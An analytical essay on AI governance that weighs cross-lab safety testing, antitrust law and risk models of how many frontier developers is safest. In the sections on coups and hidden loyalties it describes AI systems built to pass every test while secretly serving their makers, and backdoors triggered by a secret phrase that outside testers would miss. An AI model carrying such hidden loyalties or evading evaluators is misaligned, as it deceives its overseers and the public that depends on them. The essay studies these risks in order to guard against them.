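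The exercise also had limits that would weaken it as a check on catastrophe:

- It covered only models already on sale, so the findings came too late to stop a release.
- Anthropic could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning text, in which the model works through a problem before it answers.
- Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6 per cent of conversations.
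- Both companies switched off some safeguards, so the results describe the models rather than the products that customers use.
- The companies exchanged results before publishing. This prevents misunderstandings, but it would also let a developer argue against an embarrassing finding.

Anthropic expected such joint work to remain a small part of its safety testing, because it takes a lot of organising and requires expertise with unfamiliar models. It thought releasing test materials publicly would often be easier to expand. On its *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic has since announced Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to audit other models. An outsider can use such a tool without a rival's help.

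OpenAI and Anthropic planned to expand joint testing and hoped that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would adopt it too, according to iAfrica. A year later they were still negotiating, though The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that a deal was close. According to Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026), the proposed agreement would be legally binding, and neither company could keep the data it collected. It would again cover only commercial models.

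Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported wider cooperation the same month. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said it had been under way for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). An announcement from one participant is weak evidence that rivals are checking each other, because a partnership can consist of only meetings and joint statements.

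### Why a rival might keep quiet

Forethought argues that competitors have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. They plainly have the expertise, but the incentive is more doubtful, because exposing a rival can bring lawsuits, retaliation or regulation that hurts the accuser too. Rivals can also withdraw access to their models. SQ Magazine reports that Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude, over breaches of its terms of service, before the two published their 2025 results.

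Suppose n rivals all know that a developer is hiding a danger. If any of them speaks up, each gains b, because all are safer. Whoever speaks up also loses c, which is smaller than b.

1. A single rival speaks, because b is larger than c.
2. If there are several, each hopes that another will speak. In an equilibrium where all behave alike, speaking must be worth as much as staying silent.
3. Speaking is worth b − c. Silence is worth b multiplied by the chance that somebody else speaks.
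4. The two are equal when the chance that all the others stay silent is c/b. The chance that nobody at all speaks is then (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the loss from speaking (c) is half the benefit of exposure (b), the chance that somebody speaks is 100 per cent with one rival, 75 per cent with two, 65 per cent with three and 58 per cent with five. More rivals make exposure less likely. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and it is a version of Sagan's social shirking.

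Two changes to the assumptions reverse the result. If the accuser wins enough customers to cover its costs, every rival speaks. If rivals see different evidence, having more of them raises the chance that somebody notices a danger. When each of five rivals has a 20 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent. Rivals are therefore most useful for finding dangers that are visible from outside, such as flaws in a released model, and for exposing them when doing so is profitable. They are probably much less useful against dangers hidden inside a laboratory, which they seldom see. Information about the 2026 security incidents came mainly from the companies involved, their testers and journalists, rather than from competitors.

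Rivals may also share an interest in keeping quiet about risks. If every developer uses the same risky training method, a company that exposes it discredits its own products. A small group of developers can coordinate on staying quiet more easily than a large one, with or without a written agreement.

Staff can act as a check where companies do not. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. Researchers can complain at less risk to their careers when another developer could hire them, whereas with a single developer they might have to leave the field.

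But people who leave take their influence with them. If two laboratories each have a 2 per cent risk, the total is about 4 per cent. If careful staff move from one to the other, raising the first laboratory's risk to 4 per cent and lowering the second's to 1, the total rises to about 5 per cent. Dissent can also create new developers, as it did when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Felstead quotes another departing OpenAI researcher who thought that even if one laboratory acted responsibly, its competitors would cut corners, pushing everyone to speed up.

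Shared incident reports are a more dependable benefit, because one developer's discovery of a fault can warn all the others. If each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a certain fault in a year, each has a 41 per cent chance of learning about it when they share reports, compared with 10 per cent when they don't. A single developer that ran as many tests as all five might do equally well, so the gain comes mostly from pooling experience. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 worked as a warning, since it prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

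The main channel for such reports is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which agreed on voluntary information-sharing in March 2025. He notes that very few details of how it works are public. The list omits xAI and all Chinese developers, so a fault first seen at one of those companies might never be reported to the others. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* reports that Altman has backed a formal process for disclosing significant incidents to the government. A rule of that kind could cover every developer, including those outside the Forum.

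### Evaluators instead of rivals

Independent evaluators can do much of this checking without working for a competing developer. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe on their own initiative to be very low but not fully negligible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed the report independently. The evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026 would have the same access as employees, which no developer would willingly give a competitor. With that access, they could examine a model before release, when a check matters most.

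Evaluators have weaknesses of their own. WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that companies have most of the power in their relationship with evaluators, who may have conflicts of interest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Rivals' tests would face the same scientific difficulties. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in November 2026 that much testing still happened inside the companies.

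Having several developers can make evaluators more independent. A testing company with five equal clients risks a fifth of its income by offending one of them, rather than all of it, as it would with a single client. An evaluator that tests several developers can also compare their models and ask why one company's precautions are weaker than another's. Government institutes depend less on fees, and OpenAI named the American and British ones as particularly useful for building common testing tools. But a government that ran the only AI project would be a poor judge of it.

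This is a good argument for having two or three developers instead of one, but a much weaker one for having eight instead of seven. An eighth developer adds little evaluator income, expertise or basis for comparison, but is as likely as any other to cause a catastrophe.

### What antitrust law allows

Developers that want to cooperate on safety have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

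Felstead thinks a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available to developers, but it is also the most exposed to legal challenge. Under such an agreement, companies would stop developing a type of model when tests revealed dangerous capabilities, and resume when they had adequate safeguards. A court could readily see this as competitors agreeing to limit output. The rule of reason focuses on competition, so it is unclear how much weight a court would give to protecting people who aren't customers from a catastrophe.

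A promise in OpenAI's charter raises the same problem. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, the company says it will "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. A company can decide to stop competing without making an agreement, but assisting the other project presumably requires that project's consent. Felstead argues that this could turn the promise into an unlawful agreement. He also doubts that the promise will ever take effect, because the charter doesn't define which projects qualify.

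Joint testing and research carry less antitrust risk. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and a losing defendant pays actual rather than triple damages. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it does not protect an agreement to pause development. In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors, which had described arrangements unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

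Felstead suggests several remedies:

- Congress could extend the research act to pauses that respond to specific dangers, with time limits and a public process for review.
- It could exempt the sharing of information about AI dangers, as it did for cyber threats in 2015.
- The two agencies could issue new guidance.
- Developers could ask the Department of Justice to review a proposed agreement in advance, although this is slower and more burdensome for them.

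It is hard to tell how much antitrust law itself holds cooperation back. Anthropic has asked for clearer rules, and Felstead suggests that the 2025 exercise may have covered only released models because the companies feared scrutiny. But they also had other reasons to keep unreleased models from each other, including protecting trade secrets and avoiding extra work. Companies may also use antitrust law as an excuse to avoid commitments they don't want.

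Companies given an exemption to agree on pauses could also use their meetings to agree on weak standards, keep quiet about a shared fault or set requirements that newcomers can't meet. The time limits and public review in Felstead's proposal would make this harder. A law requiring every developer to stop under the same conditions would avoid the problem because the companies wouldn't need to agree with one another. It would also bind a developer that refused to join an agreement.

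## Fewer developers and the concentration of power

A government that wanted to stop developers racing could go beyond a common rule and leave only one developer. Forethought's note on a single Western project, by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers doing this by merging all the existing projects or by closing all but the leader. By "Western" they mostly mean American. Their main objection is that a single project would concentrate power so much that a small group might take permanent control.

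The argument has four steps:

1. People who try to seize power illegally need many others to cooperate, and those others can refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and experts, so plotters would need far fewer people.
3. A sole developer can keep the strongest systems for itself, hide loyalties in the systems it hands out, and become so close to the government that neither restrains the other.
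4. Rivals with similar systems make all of this harder.

### Doing without people who might refuse

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. The leaders of an AI company could build systems that pass every test but secretly serve them, such as military robots that later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few insiders could have sole use of systems far better than people at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and use them to gain power until a coup became possible. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup could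 happen even in an established democracy.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about a state project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that if the system would let the United States defeat any foreign military, as the project's supporters assume, then whoever controlled it would also have unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to contain. A race makes this worse, because the government would have to build the system quickly and in secret, without consulting the public.

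The paper assumes military dominance without defending the assumption, and points out that dominance would require an extremely rapid jump in capability. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up. Other companies could too, so the danger from a sole developer is greatest if AI improves suddenly.

At the end of 2026, AI can't replace the people a coup needs. Software can't occupy a building, and models like GPT-6.1 Astra are too unreliable for plotters to depend on. Replacing people with AI could even make a coup harder if governments bought only systems trained to refuse illegal orders, because plotters couldn't sway these systems by threatening their families, as they might with soldiers. But this protection fails if the plotters can retrain the systems, and the developer's own leaders are best placed to do that.

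### Hoarding, hidden loyalties and the state

Forethought argues that competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. A sole developer wouldn't feel this pressure, so the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI and less power relative to the developer.

One reader of the note objected that a monopolist would still want to sell its best system because it could charge far more than the system cost to run. The reply was that a monopolist with a large lead could charge a high price for a weaker model and use its best one to stay ahead.

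Having several developers doesn't guarantee that they will sell their best systems either. In the same reader's example, setting up a service costs $10 million and a lone seller would earn $100 million. If several companies sell, competition pushes the price down to the running cost and each loses its $10 million. They might therefore all decide not to sell, each expecting the others to undercut it. The reader thought this unlikely, because setting up a basic service is probably cheap and the first seller keeps an advantage. The range of models on sale in 2026 supports that view.

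But rivalry hasn't made companies release their strongest models immediately, as OpenAI's unreleased model and Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 showed. A company that withholds a model for safety also gets exclusive use of it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is being cautious or keeping the advantage for itself. Rivals limit how long that exclusive use lasts, to a few months if they are close behind.

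Secret loyalties are undetected biases in an AI system towards its developer or some other small group. Forethought's examples are a system whose advice subtly favours the group and one with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour the group can trigger. Forethought thinks a sole developer could probably install secret loyalties more easily, because fewer independent people would have the skill to expose them.

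How much rivals help expose a secret loyalty depends on its type. A backdoor might respond only to one secret phrase, so a rival could send a million test questions without finding it. Finding it probably requires access to the training data and the developer's records, which an external evaluator working inside the company might have but a competitor would not. Biased advice is easier to catch from outside. If two companies' models give different advice on a question that affects one of the companies, users have reason to be suspicious, and a third model helps show which is biased. Rivalry can also make secret loyalties easier to install, as Forethought concedes, because a chief executive in a fierce race can more easily justify skipping the internal checks that would have caught them.

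Forethought expects the American government to work closely with AI developers however many there are. The government has limited attention and only one president, so its ties with each developer will be closer if there are fewer of them. A sole developer would gain access to government resources beyond AI, and the developer and the government would become less independent of each other.

A larger field has a weakness here too. A president who wanted help with something illegal would need only one willing developer. If each developer had an independent 10 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of finding at least one would be 10 per cent with a single developer and 47 per cent with six. The remaining developers would then have to stop him.

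### The second developer and the seventh

A simple calculation shows how these two effects compare. Let a be the chance that the people in control of a given developer try to seize power with its systems. Let d be the chance that any one rival stops them, either by exposing the plan in time or by supplying systems strong enough to resist it. If there are n developers, an attempt succeeds only if all n − 1 rivals fail to stop it. With independent chances and a small a, the risk of a successful seizure is roughly

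n × a × (1 − d)^(n − 1)

Going from n developers to n + 1 multiplies this risk by (n + 1)/n, because it adds a possible plotter, and by 1 − d, because it adds a possible defender. The risk falls only if d is greater than 1/(n + 1). A second developer therefore lowers the risk only if it can stop more than half of all attempts, while a seventh has to stop more than one in seven.

The table assumes that a is 2 per cent. In the last column, a fifth of attempts are ones that no rival can stop, perhaps because the plotter is too far ahead or already controls the government.

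| Developers | Each rival stops 70% of attempts | Each rival stops 30% | Each rival stops 70%, but a fifth of attempts can't be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.54% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.22% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 7 | 0.01% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

If rivals are effective, going from one developer to two lowers risk by 0.8 percentage points, and going from six to seven lowers it by 0.02. If rivals are weak, the second developer raises risk, which doesn't return to its single-developer level until there are six developers. In the last column, risk is lowest with three developers, because each additional one adds little defence but might make an unstoppable attempt.

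The figures are invented, and fixing a at 2 per cent probably understates the benefit of a second developer. People who expect a rival to stop them may never try to seize power. A sole project may also attract people who want power, since it would be the only place to get it.

In the discussion under Forethought's note, a commenter who appears to be one of its authors thought two projects were probably better than one, and probably better than six. The commenter had grown more worried about racing because of conversations since publication. This view fits the last column reasonably well, although the commenter gave a different reason for it.

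### How many of the developers are independent

A rival that is far behind can't do much to stop the leader. Forethought worries that once AI can do AI research, the leading developer might improve its systems so quickly that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Davidson tends to define as lasting control of more than 99 per cent of economic output. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its rival when it automates its research, which then runs ten times as fast. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has made 20 months of progress at the old pace. The small gaps between developers in 2026 may therefore give less protection than they appear to.

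Forethought suggests three ways to limit such a lead:

- Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its systems.
- The leader could have to offer cheap access to models almost as good as its best.
- It could also have to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing (computing adjusted for better methods) that its best model used.

Forethought thinks measures like these could make the risk of a decisive advantage very low if governments implemented them well, though the leader would still be hugely powerful. Selling weights also adds risk, because every buyer is another organisation that could misuse or lose them.

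Several developers under one government may also protect less against concentrated power than their number suggests. Another reader of the note expected the American government to take control of AI projects before they transformed the world, but without merging them. It could use contracts, regulation or emergency powers, or ask to be kept informed. If a president could give orders to every American laboratory, six of them might offer little more protection against that president than one. Foreign developers are beyond the president's reach, but they may have no interest in protecting American democracy. Open-weight models offer an unusual safeguard because no government can recall the copies people have already downloaded. They are the hardest models for a government to monopolise, but they also carry the most risk of misuse.

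Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one company supplied all of an army's AI, a hidden loyalty in its model could affect the whole army. With three equal suppliers, it would affect about a third. Having several developers limits the damage in this way only if the government uses them all and their models don't share the flaw.

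The developers also share investors, cloud providers and chip suppliers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it put Microsoft's stake at about 27 per cent. The next month, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, signed a $38 billion deal the same month to supply computing to OpenAI. Google competes with Anthropic but also supplies it with chips. In March 2025 the New York Times reported from court filings that Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures advanced chips for both Google and Nvidia.

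The New York Times also reported that Google had no voting rights in Anthropic and no seat on its board, so a stake need not bring control. A shared investor might more plausibly discourage one company from exposing another. An investor that held 27 per cent of one laboratory and 2 per cent of a second would lose $2.5 billion overall if an exposure shifted $10 billion of value from the first to the second. But a 2 per cent stake would give it little say over what the second laboratory publishes.

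Cloud providers and chip suppliers have more direct power, because a developer can't run its models without them. Somebody who controlled the few large cloud companies could shut down most developers at once, or keep one running and cut off its rivals. The same power could also help stop a developer that was attempting a coup. The number of independent cloud providers may matter more than the number of developers in resisting a government that wants to silence every rival.

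### What a single project could promise

People who favour a single project can reply that lawmakers would design it and could write limits into it from the start. Forethought mentions that the law could restrict the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. The law could also require the project to be open about what its systems can do and how dangerous they are, and limit its ties with the government.

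Forethought objects that these limits would be set by policy, so they would be easier to reverse than competition. A company that mistreats its customers loses them to a rival regardless of government policy. But a project with no rivals keeps its promises only if someone can force it to, and Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan for doing so that seems nearly robust enough. They ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power.

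A similar question applies to several developers, because Forethought relies on the same government to regulate the race between them and secure their models. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a good single project and a good arrangement with several developers probably go together, since both depend heavily on the government doing a good job. However, if the government fails to restrain six companies, they may race dangerously but can still restrain one another to some extent, whereas nobody else can restrain a single project if the government fails to.

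One project is also easier to stop because, as one reader pointed out, fewer people need convincing that a pause is a good idea. This advantage shrinks if the government already oversees all the developers closely enough to pause them together. It also depends on whoever controls the project wanting to stop, and a group planning to seize power would not.

In one unusual case, merging American companies into one project could leave power less concentrated. Separate companies would have to get so far ahead of China that the United States could dominate the world, and merging them would have to slow the country enough for China to remain powerful. Forethought puts little weight on this case because it depends on so many conditions.

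### One trainer and many sellers

So far, "developer" has meant an organisation that both trains and sells a model, but different organisations could do these two jobs. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only pre-training (the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data) and safety testing. It would have to share models close to the best available with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

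A comment under the note describes a fuller version, called a "Pre-Training Project". The project would train the base models, assess whether they could cause a global catastrophe, and do any further training needed for this work, including building AI agents to help with its own research. The law would bar it from doing anything else. More than five companies would then adapt the models, build products, sell access and check the safety of particular uses.

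This arrangement has one trainer, so no Western rival pushes it to hurry, though a foreign one still might. It also has at least six sellers, so the trainer can't charge customers monopoly prices or use its profits and best systems to influence politics. A claim about "the number of developers" could therefore be true of trainers but not of sellers.

The comment concedes that it would take more work to see whether the project's power could really be limited in this way. There are at least three difficulties:

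- A hidden loyalty built into the base model might survive the sellers' changes and end up in all their products, which makes it a common-cause failure. The number of sellers would be no protection.
- The project would have sole use of its research agents, which may be the most valuable systems of all if AI can speed up AI research.
- Sellers would depend on the project for new models, so they would have a strong reason not to criticise it.

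Giving the sellers' safety staff access to the training records would help with the first of these, and laws guaranteeing equal access to new models would help with the last. Neither would stop insiders from using the research agents for their own purposes. The project would still need outside evaluators, just as a fully merged developer would.

Training and selling can also be split the other way. If six companies trained their own models but depended on one cloud provider to reach customers, that provider would have much of the power that Forethought fears a sole developer would have.

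### Forethought's judgement

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging the Western projects is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They think the benefits are probably too small to outweigh that harm, since the government could regulate the race and secure the models without a merger. They expect a merger to make the race with China worse, if anything.

They call the work a rough research note and consider its conclusion tentative. Their firmest advice is to people who disagree: "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't be." They also list ways they could be wrong. Several concern facts that might become clearer, such as whether the government can secure more than one project, whether it can write good rules for a new and poorly understood technology, and whether anyone can design a single project that sells advanced services without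 becoming a threat.

The answer also depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 per cent, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose a merger cut the chance of losing control by a quarter but added four percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes were equally bad. The merger would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing control were above 16 per cent without it. If that chance were 40 per cent, the merger would lower the combined risk by six points, but if it were 8 per cent, the merger would raise the combined risk by two.

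One reader made a related objection, that concentrated power is a danger only if people keep that power rather than losing it to the AI. Somebody who expects AI to take over may therefore prefer almost any careful human group to be in charge. Someone on the note's side replied that it isn't obvious whether a human dictatorship would be better than an AI one, and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. They also questioned whether a merger would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. If it wouldn't, the benefit in the example would disappear.

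Hadshar and Davidson think the choice between one AI project and several matters much less than getting a good version of whichever is chosen. A single project could be an accountable body with real limits, or it could give unchecked power to a few people close to the government. Several projects could have rules that prevent dangerous outcomes, or rules that waste safety researchers' time and prevent nothing. Hadshar and Davidson would rather people worked on measures that help in either case, such as reliable ways to keep secret loyalties out of AI systems and research into better security. If there are several developers, they suggest that any company should need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

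## When one more developer is one too many

### The test for a new developer

A company joins the frontier when it expects to earn more by joining than by staying out. Its entry benefits society only if the total gain to everyone is positive after subtracting the lives and futures that a catastrophe would destroy, and is otherwise socially excessive.

Suppose a newcomer expects a profit of $10 billion, $8 billion of it taken from rivals, and customers value its products at $30 billion more than they pay. Without any danger, society would gain $32 billion. But suppose the newcomer also raises total catastrophic risk by 0.1 percentage points, and a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, less than ten years of world output. The expected cost is then $1 trillion, about 31 times the gain. The newcomer has little reason to care, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $10 billion,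 its own expected loss is $10 million.

On these figures, society gains only if the newcomer adds less than about a 1 in 31,000 chance of catastrophe. People who give weight to future generations would consider a catastrophe worse and accept even less added risk. The hazard externality, business stealing, and the belief that somebody else will build dangerous AI anyway all encourage too much entry. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that belief keeps firms racing beyond the critical number, where even the winner expects a loss.

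There can also be too few developers. Developers that expose each other's mistakes, or make a coup harder, protect people who aren't their customers, but they can't charge those people for it. Suppose a new developer would lose $1 billion but would cut the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 0.2 percentage points, while raising the chance of other catastrophes by 0.1 points. If a dictatorship is as bad as any other catastrophe, the developer would be worth about $1 trillion to the world, yet ordinary investors wouldn't fund it. Profitability is therefore almost no guide to whether the world needs a new developer.

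### Weighing accidents against seizures of power

An invented example combines the main argument for fewer developers with the main argument for more. Each of n developers has an independent 2 per cent chance, p, of causing a disaster through an accident, a theft or misuse. If there were only one developer, a small group would have a 12 per cent chance, c, of seizing power with its systems. With n developers, that chance falls to c/n. Then

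Total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n × (1 − c/n)

| Assumptions | 1 developer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Safest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2%, c = 12% | 13.8% | 9.7% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 11.8% | 3, very narrowly |
| c = 12%, and p rises from 2% by one point for each added rival | 13.8% | 11.6% | 15.1% | 21.0% | 28.4% | 2 |
| p = 2%, c = 2% | 4.0% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.2% | 10.0% | 1 |
| c = 12%, and checks cut p to 2%/n | 13.8% | 7.9% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 4.3% | More is always safer |

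Plausible-looking changes to the assumptions move the best number of developers from one to as many as possible, so nobody can settle the question by reasoning alone.

If there are already n developers, one more adds about p to the risk of disaster and lowers the risk of a seizure from c/n to c/(n + 1), a fall of c/(n(n + 1)). It therefore reduces total risk roughly when c/p is greater than n(n + 1). By this estimate, a third developer reduces total risk if c is more than six times p, a fifth if c is more than 20 times p, and a tenth if c is more than 90 times p.

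The frontier had roughly five to ten developers at the end of 2026. Anyone who defends a field of that size purely as protection against a seizure of power has to believe that c is at least 20 times p. If p is 2 per cent, c has to be at least 40 per cent, which few people would accept. If p is 0.2 per cent, c has to be at least 4 per cent, which is much easier to believe. This argument for a large field is therefore most convincing to people who think each developer is already very safe.

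The safest number of developers is higher when their failures can share a common cause. If half of each developer's 2 per cent risk is common to all of them, four developers are slightly safer than any other number. If a dictatorship is only half as bad as the other disasters, two developers are best.

The assumption that seizure risk falls as c/n favors newcomers, because a second developer that stops few seizure attempts can make a successful one more likely.

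### Three companies that meant to make AI safer

Real developers, unlike those in the example, aren't all equally careful. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each presented their company as better for the world than leaving AI to the developers already in the field.

OpenAI's founders argued in 2015 that many AI systems would check one another. Its 2018 Charter added that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, left because he was worried about safety standards, according to HotNews.ro's *Război total*, a Romanian retelling of a Reuters investigation. He and former colleagues founded Anthropic, which argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful companies should be among those building it.

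Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. He said an AI built to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out people, because they are an interesting part of it. He also sued OpenAI for $150 billion, accusing it of "stealing a charity" by betraying its non-profit mission. OpenAI argued that Musk had wanted control of the company. According to Reuters' *OpenAI to end deal with SpaceX-owned Cursor, deepening Musk-Altman clash* (2026), a jury ruled against Musk because he filed too late, so the verdict didn't settle who was right.

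These reasons have different implications for the next entrant. If many systems check one another, almost any newcomer helps. Anthropic's argument supports only newcomers that are more careful than the rest, and every founder can sincerely believe their company will be. Something like the unilateralist's curse applies. Out of 20 people who might start a company because they think they would be more careful, the ones who go ahead are disproportionately those who overrate their own care.

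One entrant can also lead to others. HotNews.ro remarks that ChatGPT would not have existed without the researchers who later worked at Anthropic, and that Anthropic would not have existed without OpenAI. If each new developer leads on average to half of another one, admitting one eventually adds two in total (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on). Counting only the newcomer's own risk would then miss half of the effect.

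### Whether a careful newcomer helps

A careful newcomer lowers the average risk per developer but can still raise the total. Suppose there are five developers with an independent risk of 2 per cent each, and a newcomer with a risk of 0.5 per cent joins. If the other developers' risks stay the same, the average falls to 1.75 per cent but the total rises. The total falls only if the newcomer reduces the others' combined risk by more than it adds.

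| What happens | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody joins | 9.6% |
| The newcomer joins and nothing else changes | 10.1% |
| Its rivals copy its precautions, and each one's risk falls to 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Its rivals hurry, and each one's risk rises to 2.2% | 11.0% |
| It drives one of the five out and takes its place | 8.2% |
| It hires the most careful staff of one rival, whose risk rises to 3% | 11.0% |

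The newcomer leaves total risk unchanged if it cuts each rival's risk by about 5 per cent, from 2 to 1.9 per cent. That is a small improvement, so the argument for a careful entrant has some merit. But if its entry instead makes rivals hurry, and each one's risk rises by the same amount, the total added risk is twice the newcomer's own.

The best-known example of haste came in late 2022, when OpenAI learnt that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and Altman immediately told employees to speed up a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* attributes this account to four unnamed people familiar with the matter, and suggests that the AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry. If the account is right, Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over safety, brought forward the start of the commercial race before it had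 sold a chatbot.

It is unclear how much this sped up ChatGPT's release. OpenAI could hardly have released a chatbot within two weeks unless it was nearly ready, so ChatGPT would probably have appeared within months anyway. But the effect may have continued. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, told Reuters that people now expect each company to follow the other's releases. Anthropic and OpenAI also raced to list on the stock market, with Anthropic announcing its filing on 1 June 2026 and OpenAI a week later.

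On the other hand, Anthropic's entry gave OpenAI a partner for the 2025 safety tests and, in 2026, an offer on outside evaluators to match. These are real benefits, but nobody knows whether they have made OpenAI 5 per cent safer, or even whether they outweigh the earlier start.

### What its people and chips would otherwise have done

The harm or benefit from a new developer also depends on how its staff, money and computing power would otherwise have been used. Amodei helped develop the core technology behind ChatGPT, so he would probably have kept working on advanced AI anyway. If he and his colleagues had stayed at OpenAI, it might have been stronger and further ahead, with less reason to hurry, and it might have listened to them more. But if their managers had overruled them, their skill would mainly have helped a less careful company.

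For some resources, it is easier to tell whether a new developer brings in more of them or only takes them from rivals. Safety researchers it hires from outside the industry add to the total, while those it hires from a rival don't. Its funding adds to the race only if investors would otherwise have put the money into something like warehouses rather than OpenAI.

A newcomer that takes its chips from a rival doesn't add to the danger that comes from the industry having more computing, but it can still raise risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms spend more on speed and less on safety when the same resources are split among more of them.

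A newcomer's care may also not last. Gioino (2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*) reports that OpenAI eventually removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Willison (2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*) found that the 2024 version had shrunk to a single sentence, promising that artificial general intelligence would benefit all of humanity without mentioning safety.

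This is weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves, since a company can change its wording without changing its precautions. OpenAI also accepted new legal duties when it restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required its directors to consider only the charitable mission, not shareholders, when deciding on safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Still, anyone judging a newcomer should use the risk they expect it to pose over its whole life. If the careful newcomer in the table drifts to 2 per cent, the same as the other developers, total risk reaches 11.4 per cent.

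### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence, and to help it instead. This is a way for a developer to leave the race. OpenAI's stated reason is that the last stage of development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

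A promise to help the leading rival would allow many developers early on, when mistakes do less harm, and fewer near the end. In the race-to-the-precipice model, a team willing to help a rival has enmity close to zero, so it has no reason to cut corners. Its help would also widen the leader's margin.

However, the trigger fits a race with one clear leader, and in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were less than two months apart. If each had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, OpenAI could reasonably say that Anthropic was not getting there first. This kind of promise is unlikely to take effect often, because it depends on a company conceding that a competitor is both ahead and trustworthy.

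Its legal force is limited too. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, reports that the attorneys general made the new company adopt the Charter, and that one of their lawyers called this a key concession. But the group points out that the promise doesn't legally bind the company, because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles under Altman's name. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) doesn't mention stepping aside. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, because the new document doesn't withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in August. But the company has clearly stopped emphasising the promise.

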